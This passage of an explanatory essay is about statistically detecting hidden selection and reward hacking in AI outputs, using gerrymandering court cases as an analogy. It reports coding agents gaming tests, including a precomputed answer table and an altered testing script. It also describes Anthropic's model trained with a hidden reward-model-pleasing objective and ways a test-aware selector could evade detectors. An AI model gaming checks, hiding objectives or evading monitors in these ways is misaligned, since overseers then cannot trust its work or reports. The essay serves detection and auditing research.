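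In the most blatant case, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. It submitted a 2,900-line table that matched each visible test to an answer calculated in advance with an existing compiler. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the agent kept whichever version scored highest on the visible tests, so it kept the table.

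A database program had a smaller gap of 65 percentage points, passing 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the parts didn't share the information they needed to work together. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this deliberate. In a selection of programs they inspected, deliberate exploits were rare, and failures to combine features were much more common. Their measure therefore mixes cheating with ordinary incompleteness. A test with changed constants doesn't, because it is about as hard as the original.

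In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) measured how often hidden tests raise false alarms. Three coding agents, running GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted 154 programming-contest problems. The researchers hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and reviewed suspicious solutions by hand.

Fourteen solutions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Seven were reward hacks, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. The other three were heuristics, which work on many inputs but don't solve the general problem. Five of the seven hacks came from a group of nine problems with faulty tests, some of which rejected valid answers.

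On the other 145 problems, 262 honest solutions passed the visible tests and only four of them failed a hidden test, a false alarm rate of 1.5%. But hacks were so rare that only two of the nine solutions flagged on these problems were hacks.

Hidden tests also missed some bad solutions. Three heuristics from Claude passed both the visible and hidden tests. On the same 145 problems, the reviewers found three more hacks that the comparison didn't flag. Two of them failed the visible tests anyway. In the third, the agent altered the testing script but submitted a correct program.

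Asking GPT-5 to read the problem and the code worked better. On these problems, it wrongly flagged one solution by the GPT-5 and Claude agents and missed no known hacks. However, the reviewers mostly examined solutions that an automatic method had already flagged, so a hack that escaped every method would not count as a miss.

### Planting opportunities to cheat

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids confusing honest mistakes with cheating by changing the tests so that a model can pass them only by cheating. Frontier models at the time often did so, and stronger models generally cheated more.

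How often models cheat depends heavily on how the tests are wrong. On contest problems, *ImpossibleBench* found cheating rates of around 0% for GPT-5 and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the nine problems with faulty tests in *EvilGenie*, agents running GPT-5 hacked four times and agents running Claude Sonnet 4 hacked three times. Gabor and colleagues suggest that a model may be more willing to hardcode an answer that is correct but arbitrarily chosen than one that is wrong. They also point out that some of the cheating in *ImpossibleBench* consisted of correcting a faulty test. The agents were told not to do this, but a user might well want it.

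Impossible tests measure a model's tendency to cheat, but don't show whether it cheated on a particular real task. They could still help calibrate a test that does. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants known loopholes in command-line tasks and automatically records when an agent uses one. A tester could run the comparison of reward and quality on the agent's outputs, then use the records to measure the comparison's power and false alarm rate.

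### A model trained to exploit known errors

Essays and recipes have no hidden tests, and their reward often comes from a reward model. Anthropic built a useful test case in which the features a tester should remove are already known. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would like, even when users wouldn't.

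Researchers first trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. According to these documents, reward models prefer Python code with names written like totalPrice, prefer recipes that contain chocolate, and mark down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the errors. The model also began to exploit the other five, which this training had never rewarded.

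A tester could remove each feature and score the answer again. Changing the naming style in a Python program doesn't affect its behaviour, so if the reward falls, part of the reward was for the naming style. Recipes need more care, because taking chocolate out of a vegetable curry should lower the reward without harming the dish, but taking it out of brownies would also spoil them.

This method would probably miss the five errors that the training never rewarded. The simulated reward in the experiment didn't depend on the features involved, so it wouldn't fall when the tester removed them. The model included these features because it believed that reward models in general scored them highly. To detect this, the tester would have to score the answers with a reward model that actually rewarded the features, or check whether they had become more common than in the original Claude 3.5 Haiku.

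Marks and colleagues counted how often the model exploited each error when it had the opportunity. They also ran an experiment that varied whom the model might be trying to please. They showed it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models had a new preference, such as for blocks of code. They then asked about an unrelated article and checked whether the answer catered to that preference. For comparison, they repeated this with the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians. The original model catered to reward models about as often as to the other groups. The gap between the two grew during the training that rewarded exploitation, so the trained model wasn't simply more suggestible.

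Four teams then audited the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three succeeded.

- One researcher found the answer in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. A feature related to errors in reward models led the researcher to the invented documents.
- Another team combined sparse autoencoders with prefill attacks, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply and lets it continue. This took 31 researcher-hours.
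- A team that agreed not to use sparse autoencoders succeeded in 10 researcher-hours with prefill attacks and keyword searches of the training data.
- The team that could only send the model messages failed after more than 70 researcher-hours and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours.

No team succeeded by removing features and rescoring answers. The model often added irrelevant facts, such as the atomic numbers of elements, because it expected reward models to score them highly. Some teams spent time searching these facts for coded messages. Anthropic has since released an open-source replication of the model, so outside researchers could try the remove-and-rescore method on it.

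### Normal and abnormal reasons for a high score

All these comparisons require a way to recognise good work apart from the reward. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, studies what to do when there isn't one. *Heuristic Arguments* (Neyman, 2023) gives the example of a robot arm that OpenAI trained to grasp a ball. The arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to hold the ball. A second camera would expose this trick, but a more capable system might learn to fool both.

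Neyman considers a model that behaves as intended on familiar inputs, then earns a high reward on a new one. The tester wants to know whether it did so for the same reasons as before. An outlier test on the model's internal activity may give too much weight to unimportant differences and miss complicated ones. ARC instead wants to find a mathematical explanation of the model's success on the familiar inputs and treat the new reward as suspicious if the explanation doesn't also predict it.

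Such a check may not always be possible with a realistic amount of computation. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates the difficulty with Fermat's test for prime numbers. A number n passes the test for a smaller number a if dividing aⁿ by n leaves the remainder a. Prime numbers pass for every choice of a. Most other numbers fail for many choices, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every choice.

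The smallest is 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. Repeating the test with every possible a would only produce more passes. A better test, Rabin-Miller, checks an intermediate step of the calculation. If n is prime, any number whose square leaves the remainder 1 when divided by n must itself leave the remainder 1 or n − 1. But 2¹⁴⁰ leaves the remainder 67 when divided by 561, and 67² leaves 1, so 561 can't be prime.

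Mathematicians knew Fermat's test long before they had an efficient test that exposes Carmichael numbers. An AI developer might similarly have a reward that both good work and cheating satisfy, and no practical way to tell them apart. ARC's post reports no clear known case in which telling them apart efficiently is impossible, but gives only about a 20% chance that a general theorem both holds and is strong enough to rule out this kind of cheating. If no efficient method exists, studying the model's internal workings won't help either, because the tester would have nothing practical to compute. ARC's 2026 research plan lists a tool for checking whether outputs look good "for the right reasons" as an optional component.

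Experiments with simpler detectors have had mixed results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports that detectors using internal activity separated normal from anomalous behaviour very well on some tasks, but none worked consistently. In EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, the same approach did much worse on Llama 3.1 8B than on Mistral 7B for tasks other than arithmetic. Llama's internal activity differed less between normal and anomalous contexts, which made the anomalies harder to detect.

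ARC's fallback proposals include making the measurements so hard to corrupt that doing the task is easier. *Multi-step SWE* does this on a small scale by running the agent's program under a restricted account that can't read the expected outputs or change the recorded reward. ARC is wary of relying on this for very capable systems, because they might still be inclined to tamper and would be held back only as long as the defences were stronger than their ability to get around them.

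## From a small p-value to a finding of deliberate selection

Suppose a pharmacy chain has a chatbot that summarises drug leaflets. A tester finds that one summary mentions fewer side effects than any of 999 fresh summaries from the reference model, so p = 0.001. The conclusion that the company is hiding risks from its customers combines four claims, and the p-value is direct evidence only for the weakest of them.

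| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it can be false even if the claims above it are true |
|---|---|---|
| The summary is not a typical draw from the reference distribution | A small p-value from a valid test | One typical draw in a thousand does this well by chance |
| Something selected the summary | Ordinary results when the tester samples the chatbot directly | The tester used the wrong model version or temperature, or ordinary training gave the chatbot a habit of listing few side effects |
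| It was selected for leaving out side effects | Tests of rival objectives | The selector wanted short summaries |
| The selection was deliberate | Prompts, code, training rewards, internal messages, or trials that change the incentive | Nobody realised what the selection rule would remove |

Sampling the chatbot directly means collecting its summaries before any later software can choose among them. If these summaries also list unusually few side effects, the cause is probably the model or the tester's settings. If they look ordinary and the released summary doesn't, selection after sampling becomes the more likely explanation.

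Ruling out a rival objective takes a more careful comparison. Suppose the chatbot writes eight summaries and sends the shortest because customers read them on phones. Short summaries tend to mention fewer side effects, so the released one will often look like an attempt to hide risks. To check this, the tester can compare the released summary only with alternatives of the same word count. A selector that uses only length treats equally long summaries alike, so the ones it releases at any given length are a fair sample of ordinary summaries of that length. The usual rank formula then gives a valid p-value for the null hypothesis that selection depended only on length. If this p-value is also small, brevity can't be the whole explanation, although some other innocent aim still could be.

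Even if the chatbot consistently omits side effects from its summaries, the selection may not be deliberate. The company may have trained it on customer ratings without noticing that customers rated worrying summaries lower. An instruction not to alarm customers would be much stronger evidence of intent, as would a message showing that an employee noticed the missing side effects and decided to leave the system alone. To test whether the model itself is selecting deliberately, the tester can change its incentive and see whether the outputs change accordingly, as Anthropic's researchers did when they varied whose preferences a model read about.

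### The 2019 dispute

Researchers disputed whether a small p-value in the Pennsylvania test supported a claim of gerrymandering. Cho and Rubinstein-Salzedo (2019) objected in *Understanding Significance Tests From a Non-Mixing Markov Chain for Partisan Gerrymandering Claims* that a map can be a local outlier and still have a typical partisan score.

They demonstrated this with 25 precincts from Florida. There are 117,688 ways to divide these into three districts that are each in one piece, but only 927 keep the district populations within 10% of the ideal. With so few maps, they could list them all and see where any one ranked. They then ran two random walks of 10,000 steps, moving one precinct at a time.

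One walk visited 486 maps. A map that scored 0.16 on the partisan measure would have scored higher than almost every map the walk could reach, but other maps outside its reach scored higher still, and 0.16 was unremarkable among all 927. The other walk only moved back and forth between two maps. If an isolated pair like this had scored about 0.23, which is extreme among the 927, the test would not have flagged either map.

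The objection holds for the example with a score of 0.16, because the serial test would give its starting map a p-value of about 0.002. The 2017 formula gives a weaker result. A walk that divides its time equally among 486 maps spends about 1/486 of it at the starting map, so ε settles at about 0.002 and √(2ε) at about 0.064, which is not significant at the 5% level.

Cho and Rubinstein-Salzedo also objected to how Pegden described the result in court. His expert report called the Pennsylvania map a gross outlier in partisan bias among all possible maps of the state. A judge could easily take this to mean that hardly any valid map is as biased. The theorem supports a different claim, that hardly any valid map stands out so sharply from the maps around it. The US Supreme Court had asked how much partisanship is too much and had never defined gerrymandering as careful crafting.

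Chikina, Frieze and Pegden (2019) replied in *Understanding Our Markov Chain Significance Test* that the examples showed only that their test differs from another class of gerrymandering tests, which they said their critics preferred. They agreed that the tests differ and pointed out that their original paper had emphasised this.

In their one-page *Rejoinder to "Understanding our Markov Chain Significance Test"*, Cho and Rubinstein-Salzedo denied preferring any particular test. They accepted the theorem and its proof, and said they were not challenging its use as a test for gerrymandering. They maintained that only judges can decide whether it is a legal test, and that judges need to understand what it measures before deciding.

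The same distinction applies to AI outputs. A drug summary might mention fewer side effects than almost all of its rewordings, but as many as the average newly generated summary. This would suggest that something had tuned the wording, although a patient reading it would be no worse informed than usual. Conversely, a local test that only rewords sentences would probably miss a summary with no section on risks, even if that summary were among the least informative the model could write. Testers worried about harm to readers should therefore compare the output with newly generated ones, not only with close variants.

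### What the courts did with the test

Cho had already opposed Pegden in court, testifying for the legislature's leaders at the trial described in *League of Women Voters of PA v. Pennsylvania*, the state Supreme Court's 2018 opinion. The trial court found Pegden credible and rejected Cho's criticisms of his algorithm, which Cho had made without reviewing the code. It accepted Cho's narrower point that the program didn't try to keep municipalities whole or allow for the protection of incumbents. It disregarded Pegden's opinion that the map was an unconstitutional gerrymander, because that was a question of law.

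The trial court concluded that the legislature had intentionally drawn the map to favour Republicans in certain districts, but it recommended upholding the map because, in its view, the voters who sued had offered no workable standard for deciding when partisanship becomes unlawful. The state Supreme Court struck the map down by five votes to two, according to the Federalist Society's *League of Women Voters v. Commonwealth of Pennsylvania* (2018). Under the standard it adopted, a map is unconstitutional if it puts partisan gain ahead of neutral criteria such as compactness, according to LexPlug's case brief, *League of Women Voters of PA v. Cmwlth*.

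The Pennsylvania case shows that proving deliberate selection doesn't settle whether the selection was wrong. A company that picks the most polite of several answers also selects deliberately, and few users would object.

Pegden's next case concerned North Carolina's state legislative maps. The Wake County Superior Court's judgment in *Common Cause v. Lewis* (2019) describes a more cautious version of the test, in which the program protected incumbents and kept whole the same counties and municipalities as the enacted maps. Pegden repeated the analysis with other elections, partisanship measures and compactness rules, and reached the same conclusions.

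In every run, the enacted House and Senate maps favoured Republicans more than 99.999% of the comparison maps did. By Pegden's theorems, the enacted maps were therefore more carefully crafted for Republican advantage than at least 99.999% of all maps that met the constraints. This wording largely avoids Cho and Rubinstein-Salzedo's objection, because it describes how much the maps differ from nearby maps, not how biased they are. The court recognised that Pegden's comparison maps were not a baseline for neutrality, and gave his analysis "great weight".

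Other experts provided that baseline. The mathematician Jonathan Mattingly sampled nonpartisan maps and compared them with the enacted ones using votes from 17 past elections. On average, Democrats would have won 3.35 fewer House seats and 1.94 fewer Senate seats under the enacted maps than under the median sampled map. No sampled map favoured Republicans as much on this measure. A local outlier test can't provide such figures, which show a court how much the selection mattered.

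The court also had to decide which groups of counties needed new districts. For the House districts in Forsyth and Yadkin counties, Pegden ran the program 32 times, and the enacted map was more extreme than between 99.73% and 99.947% of the comparison maps. Each run alone gives a √(2ε) p-value between 0.03 and 0.07. Chikina and colleagues use this example to explain why they developed the (ε, α)-outlier, which combines many moderately extreme runs into strong evidence.

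In some other county groups, the program found few or no maps that met all the constraints. Pegden drew no conclusion about those groups, and the court accepted that the lack of a finding did not clear the mapmaker. Chikina and colleagues likewise consider the result inconclusive without other evidence when the test does not flag a map, because the random walk may not have explored enough alternatives.

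The court wrote that the only explanation for Pegden's results was that the map had been deliberately crafted for partisan advantage. The theorem makes it implausible that the map was drawn at random from the valid maps, but that alone doesn't prove partisan intent, because a mapmaker with some undisclosed innocent aim wouldn't draw at random either.

The court also had other evidence that the selection was deliberate. The defendants had admitted that the maps were drawn for partisan gain, and the files of Thomas Hofeller, who drew them, showed the same goal. The defendants had also formally stated that they used only the officially adopted criteria, so the court gave little weight to suggestions that other considerations explained the maps. Mattingly added that each county group was a separate choice, and that so many choices would almost never all lean so far the same way by accident. The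 court unanimously struck down 28 districts, according to the Harvard Law Review.

An investigator of AI outputs could seek similar evidence. A developer could make a binding statement listing every prompt, setting and selection rule in use, which would limit the innocent explanations it could offer later. Logs and internal messages would serve the same purpose as Hofeller's files, and outputs from unrelated requests would provide the separate choices.

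### How many flagged outputs were really selected

Both maps were under suspicion before anyone tested them. Someone who screens large numbers of AI outputs has no such prior reason for suspicion, so most flags can be false alarms even if the test works correctly.

Suppose a tester checks one answer from each of a million AI systems. In 100 of the systems, software selects every answer for a hidden objective, so 1 answer in 10,000 is selected. The test has a false alarm rate of 0.001 and a power of 0.8, so it flags about 80 of the 100 selected answers and about 1,000 of the 999,900 others. Only about 80 of the 1,080 flagged answers, or 7%, were selected.

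Errors in the reference model greatly reduce the share of flagged answers that were selected. If a slightly wrong reference model raises the false alarm rate from 0.001 to 0.011, the test flags about 11,000 unselected answers, and the share falls to 0.7%. Independent grounds for suspicion raise the share. If 1 in 10 of the tested answers was selected, perhaps because the tester examined only systems that a whistleblower had named, about 99% of the flagged answers would be selected at a false alarm rate of 0.001.

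The tester can also ask each of the 1,080 flagged systems a new question and test the answer. About 64 of the 80 selecting systems will be flagged again, but only about one of the 1,000 others. So about 64 of the 65 systems flagged twice, or over 98%, are selecting.

Rerunning the test on the same answer provides much less evidence of selection than testing a new one. With a threshold of 0.001 and 999 fresh alternatives, the test flags an answer only if it outranks all of them. An unselected answer has a 1/1,000 chance of outranking one set of alternatives and a 1/1,999 chance of outranking two separate sets, because it must then be the best of 1,999 answers equally likely to rank first. An unselected answer that is flagged once therefore has about a 50% chance of being flagged again, since it probably scores very high. A second flag on the same answer at most doubles the odds of selection,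 whereas one on a new answer multiplies them by 800. Even if every selected answer is flagged again, the share of flagged answers that were selected rises only from 7% after one flag to about 14% after two.

New answers help this much only if the selection is persistent. Suppose that 1,000 of the million systems each select a tenth of their answers, so the overall rate is still 1 in 10,000. About 87% of the systems flagged twice will still be systems that select, but the two tests will catch only 6 or 7 of the 1,000. To detect occasional selection, the tester needs many answers from each system.

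Retesting also doesn't correct systematic errors. If a system runs at a different temperature from the reference model, its new answers may look unusual for the same reason the first one did. Repeated flags can rule out chance, but the tester still has to rule out other innocent causes.

### Selectors that know the test

So far, the selector has simply taken the highest-scoring output. A selector that knows about the test can choose more carefully.

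Suppose the tester flags any answer in the top 5% of fresh ones. The selector draws 16 answers, discards any in the top 5% and releases the best of the rest. Discarding those answers lowers the released answer's average percentile for the hidden objective only from about the 94th to about the 89th, and the test almost never flags the answer.

The tester can counter this by looking at the whole pattern of ranks. Almost every answer from this selector beats the median, so ten answers in a row will almost certainly do so, compared with a chance of 1 in 1,024 for unselected answers. More generally, if scores range from 0 to 1 and selection raises the average score by g, then flagging outputs that score above some threshold gives a power at least g above the false alarm rate. So a selector can't hide a large average gain on a score from a tester who uses that score and has enough fresh outputs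 for comparison.

That guarantee doesn't extend to local tests, which compare an output only with its neighbours. A selector can look for outputs whose neighbours score equally well, such as a drug summary with an outline that leaves no room for side effects. Cho and Rubinstein-Salzedo's isolated pair of maps would escape detection for the same reason. Clark and colleagues ask whether a mapmaker could game the test. They found that the test's power depended mainly on the measure of bias, so some kinds of bias may be easier to hide than others.

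Training a model against a local test encourages it to evade the test. If the developer penalises every flagged output, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the hidden objective or by finding high-scoring outputs whose neighbours also score highly. If something else in the training still rewards the hidden objective, training will tend to favour the second option, because those outputs earn the reward and avoid the penalty. Fewer flags after such training would not show that selection had stopped.

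Something similar happened in research on adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly to make an image classifier give the wrong label. Further small changes often remove the wrong label, so researchers built detectors that blurred an image slightly or added random noise and checked whether the label changed. Many of these detectors worked well against attacks designed without them in mind, but lost most of their power once attackers searched for images that kept the wrong label under the same changes. Those attackers could measure their progress precisely and try again as often as they liked, and a model in training has much the same advantage.

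A selector that adapts to the test doesn't raise the false alarm rate, which depends only on unselected outputs, but it does make a negative result less informative. The tester can make evasion harder by keeping the test out of training and by choosing at random among several scores and perturbation sizes after the output is fixed. The selector would then have to find outputs that look ordinary on all of them.

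### What a credible report must disclose

- *The claim.* Which of the four claims the tester is making, and whether the output is unusual among its close variants, among fresh outputs or both.
- *The reference distribution.* The model version, prompt and sampling settings, with results for outputs known to be free of hidden selection.
- *The alternatives.* How the tester made them, how many there were, how much they differed from the original, and why the false alarm bound applies.
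- *The score.* When the tester chose it, every other score and setting tried, and the correction for trying them.
- *The search.* How the output came to be tested, how many others the tester examined, and the assumed base rate of selection.
- *The result.* The exact rank and p-value, the size of the effect in terms that matter to users, and any tests that were inconclusive.
- *The power.* How often the test detects outputs selected on purpose, including by a selector that knows the test.
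- *Other explanations.* Which innocent causes the tester checked, and what evidence of intent exists apart from the statistics.
- *The materials.* The code, random seeds and alternatives, so that critics can examine the test itself.
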